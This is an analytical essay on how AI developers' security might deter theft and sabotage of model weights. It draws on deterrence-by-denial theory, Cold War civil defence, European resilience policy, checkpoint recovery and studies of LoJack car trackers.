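# Deterring the theft and sabotage of AI models through developers' security

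## How defensive security could deter theft and sabotage of AI models

Companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend money on security to stop outsiders and dishonest employees from stealing or damaging the models. Encryption, guards and monitoring software do this mostly by making attempted attacks fail. Security may also deter attacks by persuading would-be attackers that an attempt is not worth the trouble, an effect strategists call deterrence by denial. They developed the idea during the Cold War for armies and nuclear weapons, and researchers have since applied it to terrorists, thieves and computer intruders. If security also deters attacks on AI developers, counting only blocked attacks underestimates the protection their spending buys.

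### What an attacker could steal or damage

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the computer files containing them can run the model without its developer. Model theft means taking these weights, or copying the model's abilities, without the developer's permission. An attacker can copy abilities without breaking in, by sending the model many questions and training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, altering or interrupting a model, its training or the computers it runs on. A saboteur might insert corrupted examples into the training data, or cut the power to a data centre during a training run.

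Possible attackers range from non-state actors, such as criminal groups, activists, employees and lone intruders, to intelligence services with large budgets and years to work. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into classes by capability and matches a level of protection to each. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and warn that developers face threats from states that exceed what any single company can address. Several of them disclose that they work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers.

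A successful theft would matter beyond the developer's losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push the large companies to deploy their models safely. It also says that protection varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

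### Denial, punishment and defence

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, first in a 1959 monograph called *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and later writers still use his distinction. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail or gain little, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer for it afterwards. Troops who can stop an invasion at the border deter by denial, and nuclear missiles aimed at the invader's cities deter by punishment.

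Snyder distinguished both of these from defence. In a passage quoted by Yamashita in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, he says that deterrence acts on the enemy's intentions, while defence acts on the enemy's capability to do damage. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) tried to fit the two into one framework so that a government could balance them. At an AI developer, defence in this sense mostly means prevention, or stopping attempted attacks.

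Deterrence and defence are easy to distinguish in theory but much harder to separate in practice, because the troops who discourage an invasion are the same troops who would stop it. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) concede in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army, that pure denial may be indistinguishable from simple defence. Nearly all security spending therefore helps to stop some attacks from succeeding, but it remains unclear whether it also reduces the number of attempts, and by how much.

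Private companies have little choice but to rely on denial because they have few ways to punish attackers. A company can dismiss an employee, sue a rival or give its evidence to the police, but it cannot imprison anyone or impose sanctions. If it broke into an attacker's computers in retaliation, it would risk breaking the same laws as the attacker. A lawsuit is nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service. Governments are responsible for a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, which the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked as the top priority.

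Denial has advantages over punishment. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, point out that denial, unlike punishment, doesn't require the defender to know who attacked, which is often hard to establish in cyberspace. They add that a defender can demonstrate a defence more easily than a willingness to retaliate, and that the defence is still useful when deterrence fails. Their article is conceptual, and they make no claim about how well any particular policy works. Evidence from wars also favours denial, though it may have limited relevance here. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, cites two empirical studies of military strategy that both concluded denial was more effective than punishment.

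### The attacker's calculation

The logic of deterrence fits in one line. An attack is worthwhile if

pB > C + qS

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the reward if it does, so pB is the reward the attacker can expect on average. C is the cost of the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. q is the chance that the attacker gets caught and S is the penalty that follows, so qS is the expected penalty.

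Alexander George's version of the calculation, which Yamashita reproduces, has only one probability, the chance of retaliation, and assumes that the attacker either suffers retaliation or enjoys the gain. This suits an invasion better than a theft, because a thief could steal a model's weights and still be arrested a year later, or could fail and never be identified. The chances of success and capture therefore need separate variables.

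Dividing both sides by p gives the attack threshold, the smallest reward at which an attack is worth attempting:

B* = (C + qS) / p

Suppose, as an invented example, that a criminal group sees a 20% chance of stealing a model worth $50m to it (p = 0.2, B = $50m). The attempt costs $4m, the chance of capture is 30%, and the penalty is equivalent to losing $5m. The expected reward is $10m and the expected cost is $4m plus $1.5m, or $5.5m, so the attack pays. The threshold, the value of B at which the attack would break even, is $27.5m. The table varies one or two of these invented figures at a time.

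| Change to the example | Expected reward (pB) | Expected cost (C + qS) | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $5.5m | Yes |
| p = 0.1 | $5m | $5.5m | No |
| B = $25m | $5m | $5.5m | No |
| S = $10m | $10m | $7m | Yes |
| B = $1bn | $200m | $5.5m | Yes |
| B = $1bn and p = 0.1 | $100m | $5.5m | Yes |

Halving either the chance of success or the reward deters the group. Doubling the penalty does not, because the group expects to face it less than a third of the time. An attacker who values the same model at $1bn attacks despite any of these changes.

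Halving p doubles the threshold, from $27.5m to $55m. This deters attackers whose reward lies between those two figures. Those who value the model at less than $27.5m would not have attacked anyway, and those who value it at more than $55m still will. They will fail more often, which is a real gain, but it is prevention rather than deterrence. How much a security measure deters therefore depends on how many attackers fall within the range it covers, which a developer will rarely know.

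Deterring an attacker with $1bn at stake would take six halvings of the chance of success, to about 0.3%. Five would raise the threshold only to $880m, and the sixth would raise it to $1.76bn.

The first halving of a strong attacker's chance of success may also be hard to achieve. In Nakao's model of war, the attacker's chance of winning depends on the two sides' relative strength, raised to a power greater than one, so a much weaker defender gains almost nothing from its early spending. With his illustrative values (an attacker of strength 2 and an exponent of 3), a defender of strength 0.5 leaves the attacker a 98% chance of winning. Doubling the defender's strength to 1 only lowers this to 89%. At equal strength the chance is 50%, and at strength 4 it is 11%. Nakao concludes that very weak defenders should put everything into punishment, an option companies lack. His model describes armies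 and may not apply to computer intrusion, but it gives a reason to doubt that moderate security does much to discourage a state.

The inequality treats an attack as a yes-or-no decision, but attackers also choose how hard to try, and even partial security can affect that choice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models prevention as both blocking a share of the harm directly and making the attacker invest less in the means of attack. In the paper's numerical example, the attacker's investment falls from 4.0 to 0.07 as prevention rises. Half of each marginal reduction in harm comes from blocking and half from deterrence, so a level of prevention that would halve the harm by blocking alone cuts it to a quarter. These figures follow from the model's equations and assumed parameters, so they illustrate how deterrence could double the value of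 security but are not evidence that it does.

Deterrence might also cost a defender too much. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a game in which the defender of an AI system first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. The attacks in this game come through the system's inputs, such as malicious prompts, rather than through theft of weights. They calculate the lowest spending that deters attack separately from the spending that serves the defender best, and under some conditions the defender does best to spend nothing on either finding or repairing weaknesses. Their analysis of testing also bears on how far p can fall. When a system keeps growing, every particular weakness may eventually be repaired while some other weakness remains open at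 any given moment, which favors a patient attacker.

### Making the stolen thing worth less

Most security lowers p, but the table shows that lowering B works equally well. Reducing what a successful attack is worth, for example by making the stolen thing unusable, is a part of deterrence by denial called benefit denial. If a developer's weights could run only on special hardware inside its own buildings, a thief might steal the files and be unable to use them. Gekker and colleagues include a similar measure among their priorities, a tamper-resistant hardware module that guards weights against theft or misuse. Such a measure could deter the attacker with $1bn at stake even where several halvings of p could not, provided that it made the files worthless and the attacker had no way around it.

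Fast recovery could deter sabotage, since someone who wants to delay a rival's model by three months gains little if the rival can restore the training run from a backup in an afternoon. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, faster repair lowers the attacker's expected return by shortening the time a system stays compromised, even though it doesn't make compromise less likely. The closest military idea is what Zilincik and Sweijs call strategic effect reduction, which frustrates the enemy after an attack has done its damage.

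### What else the attacker could do

So far the attacker has compared an attack with doing nothing, and has counted doing nothing as worth zero. Real attackers have other options. If V stands for the net value of the best of them, the attack is worthwhile only when

pB − C − qS > V

Nakao's inequality has a term of this sort, the payoff from leaving things as they are.

Suppose two developers are each exactly like the one in the example, so that an attack on either is worth $4.5m after costs. The first improves its security slightly, which lowers p from 0.2 to 0.18. An attack on it is still worth $3.5m, but the attacker chooses the second developer, where an attack is still worth $4.5m. Attacks on the first developer stop, and it may well conclude that its security deters attackers, but the number of attacks in the industry has not changed.

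Protecting one target can shift attacks to another target, method, place or time, which is called displacement. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call the shift between targets risk transfer and warn that the new target may be one the defender values highly. Displacement is plausible because security varies among AI developers, but its extent depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants any capable model to run without restrictions has many targets to choose from, while someone who wants the most capable model has very few and is more likely to change method, for example by bribing an employee or turning to distillation.

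Bad alternatives can also lead an attacker to go ahead. Mazarr and colleagues stress that governments weigh a course of action against other courses. They give the example of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Soviet leaders were so worried about losing an allied government that they played down the risks of invading. In the inequality, V was negative for them. Similarly, once the developer has halved the criminal group's chance of success, the attack loses $0.5m on average, but if doing nothing would cost the group $3m, attacking is still its best option. From a review of 39 cases of American deterrence since 1945 and four detailed histories, Mazarr and colleagues conclude that the attacker's motivation is the first and in some ways the decisive factor. Their study covered large-scale aggression between states and excluded non-state actors.

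### What the attacker believes

Every quantity in the inequality is the attacker's estimate. The attacker decides whether to attack based on its estimate of p, although the true value determines how likely the attack is to succeed. Suppose that the developer in the example halves the true chance of success and tells nobody. The criminal group still thinks the chance is 20%, expects $10m against a cost of $5.5m, and attacks. The defence will probably prevent the theft, but it has not deterred the attempt. Conversely, a bluff that convinces the group its chance has dropped to 10% would deter the attack even though the developer's security has not improved.

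Deterrence therefore needs signalling, which means letting attackers learn of a defence so that it changes what they expect. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that, for armies to deter an aggressor, the aggressor has to know that they can inflict serious harm in defence. Snyder argues that denial persuades better than punishment, partly because an enemy can see a division of troops but has to guess at the defender's intentions when threatened with punishment.

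The comparison with AI developers is weaker here than it looks, because an outsider cannot see encryption, access controls or background checks, and a company that describes them in detail may help an attacker plan around them. The company can publish a general commitment or the results of an outside audit, but either is vague enough that an attacker might discount it. However, an attacker does not need to be certain to be deterred. According to a review in the journal per Concordiam of a book on deterrence by denial, defences only have to be good enough to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or cost a great deal, though a highly motivated challenger may go ahead anyway.

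Attackers do not always calculate whether an attack is worthwhile. Mazarr and colleagues find that decisions for war usually take shape gradually, over months or years, and that participants often cannot say afterwards when they decided. Their standard example of leaders who ignored clear evidence of risk is Japan in 1941. A reckless intruder, or an employee with a grudge, may attack on odds that would deter a professional thief. The inequality is best used to identify what a defence could change.

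### Attacks that never happen

A deterred attack leaves no trace, such as a broken lock or a log entry, and the person who decided against it has no reason to tell anyone. Everyday deterrence, which strategists call general deterrence, is even harder to detect. As Mazarr and colleagues describe it, a potential aggressor may stop considering the attack at all, in which case even someone with access to the aggressor's private papers would find no record of a decision.

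Counts of reported thefts alone cannot show whether better security deterred thieves. Suppose AI developers report 20 thefts out of 100 attempts one year, then improve their security and report 10 thefts the next. The drop could reflect prevention, if there were again 100 attempts and only one in ten succeeded, or deterrence, if there were 50 attempts and one in five succeeded. The other 50 attempts might also have been aimed at companies abroad that publish nothing, or thieves might have taken 20 models again and escaped notice in half the cases.

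According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had reported other security breaches. Successful deterrence could explain the absence of confirmed thefts, but so could few attempts, failed attempts, or thefts that the victims did not notice or disclose. Morral and Jackson described deterrence as poorly measured and poorly understood even in counterterrorism, a field with far more incidents to study.

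Some fields have better evidence of deterrence than others. Counts of failed attempts help, because prevention alone cannot explain a fall in attempts. It also helps if attackers heard about a defence before it was working, or only after it had been working for a while, because researchers can then separate the effect of attackers' beliefs from the effect of physical obstruction. In a few settings, researchers can run experiments in which they tell only some attackers about a defence.

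The first question in each case is what the attackers knew about the defence, since they could not have been deterred by something they had not noticed. It also matters what they wanted and how badly, because that determines whether a lower chance of success could have changed their minds. Analysts also need to find out whether the attackers gave up, waited, or chose another target.

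## Civil defence as a deterrent in the nuclear age

Civil defence protects a country's people, industry and government from the effects of an attack. During the Cold War it consisted of shelters, plans for evacuating cities, stockpiles of food and medical supplies, and arrangements for keeping a government running after an attack on its capital (continuity of government). These measures could not stop a bomber or a missile, so if civil defence discouraged attacks, it did so by reducing what an attack would achieve. This makes it a useful case for studying benefit denial.

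Shelters are expensive to build, but people can use them at short notice. Evacuation costs little until leaders order it. But according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, evacuation depends on several days' warning and detailed plans for moving, housing and feeding millions of people.

Supporters claimed that civil defence would save lives in a war and make war less likely. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) combined both ideas, aiming to reduce the catastrophe of a nuclear attack and to give the United States more freedom of action in its foreign policy and in a "broad deterrence strategy". The claim about saving lives was mostly a matter of physics and logistics, while deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders would think.

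### From Kahn to Reagan

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, was an early advocate of the deterrence claim. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) argued that a thermonuclear war would be a limited catastrophe, though in some ways an unprecedented one. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished between deterring a direct attack on the United States, deterring very provocative acts elsewhere (such as an invasion of Western Europe), and deterring smaller aggression through limited countermeasures.

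Kahn valued civil defence mainly as a way to deter provocations elsewhere. If the Soviet Union put pressure on West Berlin, an American threat of war would be hard to believe while Soviet rockets could destroy American cities in reply. He compared this vulnerability to signing a non-aggression treaty with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. Civil defence, together with suitable military forces, would give the United States a "credible capability for initiating a war". This argument depended on the Soviets believing that an American president might fight, whether or not they cared if Americans could rebuild. Kahn also wanted civil defence as insurance against a war that began unintentionally.

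President Kennedy disagreed, telling Congress in May 1961 that civil defence "cannot deter a nuclear attack". *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), a history for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, quotes the speech at length. Kennedy reasoned that only a strong and invulnerable retaliatory force would deter an attack. Civil defence was not needed for deterrence if a country had such a force, and was a poor substitute if it did not. He justified shelters as insurance against irrational leaders, miscalculation and accidents.

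Kennedy nevertheless started the largest programme of the period. By his death in November 1963, surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces in existing buildings, of which 70 million were ready for use and 14 million had supplies. Congress then refused to pay for more, and President Johnson's administration let the programme shrink.

Deterrence returned as an official aim under President Carter. His Presidential Directive 41, of September 1978, treated civil defence as part of the American strategic posture. In Blanchard's summary, the programme was to "enhance deterrence and stability", make Soviet coercion in a crisis less likely, and help the population and its leaders survive. It was also to include plans for evacuating cities and to be adaptable to natural disasters. The directive set no date for completing this work. The civil defence budget for 1980, the first his administration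 prepared after the directive, was the lowest on record, adjusted for inflation.

In the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), also known as National Security Decision Directive 26, President Reagan called civil defence, along with continuity of government, emergency mobilisation and secure communications, "an essential ingredient of our nuclear deterrent forces". Civil defence was meant to help maintain the perception that the strategic balance favoured the United States, and to make the country harder to coerce. Reagan still described offensive nuclear forces as the main factor in deterrence.

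Reagan's directive also set the goal that, by the end of 1989, about 80% of the population would be able to survive an attack, provided there was enough warning to disperse people and the Soviets aimed mainly at military and industrial sites. Planners were to prepare for 4 million blast shelter spaces for key workers. A directive three weeks earlier had listed the survival of "at least 80 percent" among the programme's main objectives. The later directive softened this to "a substantial portion" but kept 80% as a planning goal.

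Congress never paid for a programme on this scale. The table gives Blanchard's figures for several budgets, without adjustment for inflation.

| Fiscal year | President | Request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | $403m | $31.75m |
| 1962 (supplement) | Kennedy | $207.6m | $207.6m |
| 1965 | Johnson | $358m | $105.2m |
| 1983 | Reagan | $252m | $147.8m |
| 1984 | Reagan | $253m | $169m |

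The 1983 request was the first instalment of a seven-year plan that would have cost about $4.2bn. By 1987 the claim about deterrence had become less prominent. The opening sentence of the White House's *U.S. Civil Defense* (1987) describes civil defence as part of the overall national security posture and doesn't mention deterrence.

### How surviving an attack might deter one

The directives barely explain how civil defence would deter anyone. The documents and debates around them suggest three mechanisms, which all involve shelters but otherwise have little in common.

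One way civil defence can deter an attack is by helping a country survive and rebuild, which reduces the attacker's reward, B. This was the weakest part of the case for civil defence against nuclear attack. An official review in 1978 estimated that a major exchange would destroy 70–90% of each country's industrial targets regardless of civil defence. The review's summary accompanies *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, a memo by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, then on the National Security Council staff. Huntington acknowledged that any judgement about the world 30 days after a nuclear war was mostly conjecture. Some analysts thought that a large surviving population would help recovery, while others thought it might exhaust the remaining food and medicine. Either way, an attacker who wanted to eliminate the United States as an industrial power could expect to succeed.

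Civil defence can also help a country resist coercion by reducing what an enemy can gain from a threat, even if no attack takes place. A 1976 White House paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes a fear that the Soviets could evacuate their cities during a crisis and then issue an ultimatum. With Americans still at home, the president would have far more to lose from calling the bluff. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, had ordered evacuation planning in 1975 partly so that the United States could respond by evacuating its own cities.

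The remaining mechanism is Kahn's, in which civil defence makes the defender's own threats more believable. It regained support in the 1970s, when American strategists planned for limited nuclear wars. Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe the proposed expansion of civil defence as an attempt to make the limited-war posture more credible by protecting civilians from limited Soviet attacks. Supporters of a larger programme in the 1978 review added that allies in NATO and Japan might stop believing in American protection if far more Soviet than American citizens would survive a war. This mechanism is a form of deterrence by punishment, since the shelters deter by making retaliation more likely.

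A company can use only the recovery mechanism, since it has few ways to retaliate and does not bargain with hostile governments over the fate of a population. Good backups do give it less reason to pay extortionists, such as criminals who encrypt its files and demand money. But the payment is the criminals' reward, so backups deter them by lowering B, just as recovery deters any other saboteur.

### Why critics doubted it

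One objection was that an attacker could cancel the protection by using more weapons or aiming them differently, for less than the shelters would cost to build. The 1978 review partly supports this. Shelters and reinforced buildings cannot move, so an attacker can target them or change a bomb's size and the height at which it explodes. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, described a similar way around missile defences. An attacker could explode bombs on the ground upwind of a defended city and let the fallout kill its inhabitants. He therefore insisted that fallout shelters come before anti-missile systems.

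Evacuation was harder to counter. Huntington's summary gives uncertain estimates for the mid-1980s. If Americans stayed in the cities, 35–65% would initially survive a major exchange, or 25–40% if the Soviets deliberately targeted the population. If most of them evacuated successfully, the figures were 60–90% and 50–70% respectively. Retargeting reduced the benefit of evacuation but did not remove it. However, the estimates assumed about a week's warning, and timing mattered. An American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would have killed 30 million more people than an attack after it was complete.

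Critics also worried that civil defence could look like preparation for starting a war. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959) listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear, including destroying its targets despite the enemy's civil defence. He thought that even modest civil defence could keep the damage from ten bombs within tolerable limits. A country with good shelters would therefore have less to fear from retaliation if it struck first, and the other side could not reliably tell whether it intended to. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-missile systems, and several of the negotiators later said that both sides had implicitly accepted remaining vulnerable to each other. Blanchard points out that highly effective civil defence could have upset this arrangement in the same way as anti-missile systems.

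Supporters replied that waiting was the provocative course. In 1966 a group that included Kahn and Steuart Pittman, Kennedy's former head of civil defence, wrote to Johnson that starting preparations in a crisis might be too alarming, so they needed to be in place beforehand. This argument works well for shelters but poorly for evacuation, which became the main American plan in the following decade. It also does not answer the objection to Kahn's own version of deterrence. If civil defence makes an American threat to start a war more believable, Soviet leaders have some reason to treat civil defence as preparation for war. The Defense Monitor's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) criticises the programme as an attempt to make nuclear war plans credible to the Soviets and acceptable to Americans.

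The American programme was also unconvincing. The evacuation plans of 1978 needed about a year of extra preparation before they could be carried out. Huntington favoured a programme that would cut this to one or two weeks and, on the review's middle estimates, save about 55 million more people, at a cost of $1.625bn over five years instead of $700m. Congress never funded it in full. In its report on Reagan's 1983 request, which Soviet officials could read, the House Appropriations Committee said it did not believe the relocation plan would work. Huntington answered sceptics that modest protection was better than none, because nobody knew how destructive a war would be. This argument supports civil defence as insurance, but not as a deterrent.

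Some participants in the 1978 review thought an unconvincing programme could do harm, because it might persuade a country's own leaders that they could limit the damage and so encourage them to take greater risks. An AI developer with untested backups could similarly overestimate its ability to recover and spend less on keeping intruders out.

The evidence does not settle whether civil defence deterred anyone. The 1978 summary lists the assumptions behind the case for and against, but neither list includes an example of American civil defence changing a Soviet decision. Goure (1963), in *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy*, found that Soviet leaders considered a long nuclear war likely enough to justify considerable investment in surviving it. They may plausibly have paid attention to American shelters too, but this does not show that the shelters altered their plans. The Soviet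 Union also never attacked during four decades in which American civil defence was mostly weak. The threat of nuclear retaliation could have deterred it without shelters, as Kennedy said it would.

### Resilience in Sweden and NATO

European governments have since returned to the idea, usually under the name of resilience. In 2015 Sweden resumed planning for what it calls total defence, which combines the armed forces with civil defence and requires residents aged 16 to 70 to help if war comes. In late 2024 the government sent households a new edition of a brochure on preparing for crisis or war. It includes advice on water, food and shelters, and an instruction to treat any report that Sweden has stopped resisting as false. Potential enemies can read the brochure too, so it also signals to them that Sweden intends to resist.

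NATO's leaders agreed in 2016 on seven basic requirements for national resilience, including continuity of government and dependable supplies of energy, food and water, and they explicitly linked resilience to deterrence. Both policies rely more on the recovery mechanism than American civil defence did. They also prepare for sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional war, after which a country could realistically restore its power supply or railways.

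It is very hard to judge whether these policies have discouraged Russia, because Russian war plans are secret. Sweden also joined NATO in 2024 and has increased its military spending. If Russia did become less willing to attack Sweden, Sweden's allies and armed forces would be at least as likely an explanation as its civil defence.

### Recovering a sabotaged training run

Training a large model can take months, and machines fail during that time, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other information needed to resume training from that point. A checkpoint can also limit the effect of sabotage, as long as the saboteur cannot reach it. The developer may also need spare computers to continue the run and staff who have practised restoring a checkpoint.

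Suppose a saboteur working for a rival company gains $1m for each day that it delays a developer's training run. An attempt costs $5m and has a 50% chance of success, and the expected penalty is $1m. The saboteur expects a successful attack to delay the run by thirty days, either because the last safe checkpoint is a month old or because the developer would need that long to replace damaged computers. The expected reward is half of $30m, or $15m, and the expected cost is $6m, which leaves an expected profit of $9m.

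If the developer can lose at most one day, the expected reward falls to $500,000 and the saboteur loses $5.5m on average. Even a saboteur who was certain to succeed would lose money. The attack threshold is $12m, so in this example the developer deters the saboteur by recovering in less than twelve days. Recovering even faster limits the damage from attacks that happen anyway. A rival government that valued each day's delay at more than $12m would still attack to cause a single day's delay.

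The recovery plan deters only saboteurs who know about it. Companies can describe their recovery drills in general terms without revealing where they keep the checkpoints, so recovery is easier to signal than many other defences. Good backups are also unlikely to alarm anyone, because they do not make a company more dangerous to its rivals.

The objection about extra warheads also applies to AI sabotage. At the original cost per attempt, causing thirty days' delay one day at a time would take an average of sixty attempts and cost $360m. But a saboteur who keeps access to the developer's systems might be able to repeat the attack for $100,000, including the risk of capture, and would expect to gain $500,000 each time. Recovery therefore has to include finding and removing the intruder as well as restarting the training run.

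Frequent checkpoints can also fail to protect against slow, hidden damage. If a saboteur corrupts the training data and nobody notices for thirty days, the latest checkpoint contains the damage too. The developer has to return to a copy from before the attack, so it loses a month of training even though it saved its work every day. It can avoid this only by keeping older checkpoints and testing for tampering often enough to know which of them are clean.

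The comparison between shelters and evacuation suggests keeping checkpoints in several places, because an attacker who finds the only store can concentrate on it. But each additional checkpoint is another copy of the weights that the developer has to protect from thieves. Encrypting the copies and storing the keys separately reduces the risk of theft but does not eliminate it.

Recovery does nothing to deter theft. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights and can continue training immediately, but it cannot recall the thief's copy.

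## What car trackers and phone locks did to theft

Car and phone thefts happen often enough for researchers to count them, which makes them much easier to study than nuclear war. Protection has also reached some cities and models before others, so researchers can compare thefts with and without it. Economists call such a comparison a natural experiment when nobody arranged the difference for research. Two natural experiments concern LoJack, a radio tracker for stolen cars. Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had it, while thieves in Mexico knew which models did.

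A LoJack transmitter is about the size of a deck of cards, and the installer hides it in one of many places in the car. When the owner reports a theft, a remote command switches it on and the police follow its signal. The tracker doesn't stop a thief from driving away, and a tracked car still counts as stolen even if the police find it an hour later. A fall in recorded thefts therefore means that thieves tried to steal fewer cars, not that more attempts failed.

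### Hidden trackers in American cities

LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. It spread city by city because it needed local police to cooperate. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this gradual spread to estimate LoJack's effect on theft. Their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides about the study.

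*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a study, reports that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of the state. Theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These figures compare theft before and after LoJack's introduction, so other causes may have contributed. The study estimates that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there is no sign that car thieves switched to burglary or that all crime was falling together.

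The size of the effect is surprising, because only about 2% of a city's cars had a tracker five years after LoJack arrived. Police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had a tracker. But if thieves choose cars at random and 2% have trackers, the average chance of arrest rises by only 4%, for example from 5% to 5.2%, which is too little to matter much to someone who steals a single car for a joyride.

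The risk is much greater for a chop shop, a workshop that dismantles stolen cars for parts, because one tracked car can lead the police to the shop. The Notre Dame slides assume that 3% of cars have trackers. At that rate, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one tracked car (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

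Part of the fall in thefts may therefore not have been deterrence. Thieves in prison cannot steal cars, and others may have stopped because their usual buyer had closed, even if they had never heard of LoJack. The theft figures don't show how much of the fall came from these effects and how much from thieves who gave up because they knew about the trackers.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional tracker in a high-crime area benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, but that buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit. A rough calculation shows why. The cities with LoJack had about 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents. If there was one car for every two residents, thieves took about 3.6% of cars each year. The average loss was roughly $4,000 without a tracker and $1,000 with one, so a tracker saved its owner about $108 a year. It also prevented a third of a theft somewhere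 in the city, which saved other people about $1,333.

LoJack later cost $695, according to a newspaper column that Schneier quotes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*. At that price, a tracker would pay for itself in about six months counting everyone's savings, but would take more than six years counting only its owner's. Owners with theft insurance gained even less, because the insurer bore most of the loss. Some insurers offered discounts for trackers, but Ayres and Levitt thought these were far too small.

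Boston's figure is also hard to reconcile with the history of theft in Massachusetts. Insurance Journal (2014) cites an insurance industry account that thefts across the state fell from 1976, levelled off in the mid-1980s and began falling again in 1994. LoJack's first eight years coincided with the flat period. Either thefts rose elsewhere in the state while Boston's halved, or what was described as levelling off was a moderate decline. There does not seem to be a direct replication of the American study to settle the matter.

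### Advertised trackers in Mexico

In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to fit LoJack in selected new models, and its dealers advertised which ones had it. The programme began in 2001 with the Ford Windstar in the state of Jalisco and grew to nine models in four states, which contain Mexico City and Guadalajara. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studied thefts that drivers reported to insurers between 1999 and 2004.

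The results are unlikely to reflect unusually careful drivers choosing protected cars, because buyers could not choose whether to have the tracker and Ford charged the same price throughout the country. Ford's executives said they wanted to sell more cars rather than reduce theft, and theft of the models they chose had not been rising or falling unusually beforehand.

Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state and the age of the cars. Comparing the LoJack states with the rest of the country could have exaggerated the benefit, because thefts in other states would rise if thieves moved there. The table gives his estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

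| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Theft of the protected models fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 22 a year, offsetting 18% of the 119 thefts avoided. Most of this increase was nearby. Theft of these models rose by 156% in the closest third of the other states, while Gonzalez-Navarro found no statistically clear change farther away.

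This kind of displacement is also evidence of deterrence. If arrests alone had caused the fall, thefts of the same models would not have risen in neighbouring states. Thieves, or the dealers who bought from them, apparently still wanted these models and looked for them where the cars had no trackers.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other car models, and inferred that thieves were mostly supplying parts for particular cars. However, the table shows that this result is imprecise. His data are consistent with a large fall in thefts of other models in the LoJack states, but also with 165 extra thefts, which would more than cancel the 119 avoided. The 18% figure is best read as the part of the displacement that he could measure.

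The results also changed between drafts. In an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro reported a 55% fall in theft of protected cars and concluded that additional thefts in neighbouring states had offset most of that fall. The revision largely kept the finding that advertised trackers deterred theft, but not the estimate of how much theft they displaced.

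### Hidden and visible protection

The two countries used the same device, so the difference in who benefited probably came from whether thieves could tell which cars had it. Gonzalez-Navarro's draft includes a model in which a thief weighs the price a chop shop will pay against the chance of losing the car and going to jail. If thieves cannot tell which cars have trackers, they must treat every similar car as equally risky. Choosing another car on the same street does not lower the risk, so they have to accept it, leave the area or stop stealing, and the owners of unprotected cars benefit too.

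If thieves know which cars have trackers, they can avoid those cars and steal something else. Protection then helps the people who have it but may harm those who don't. Locks and barbed wire often work this way.

For hidden trackers to deter theft, thieves must know that some cars carry them, but not which ones. Trackers can also move thieves to another area, although Ayres and Levitt found that theft fell outside the central cities as well.

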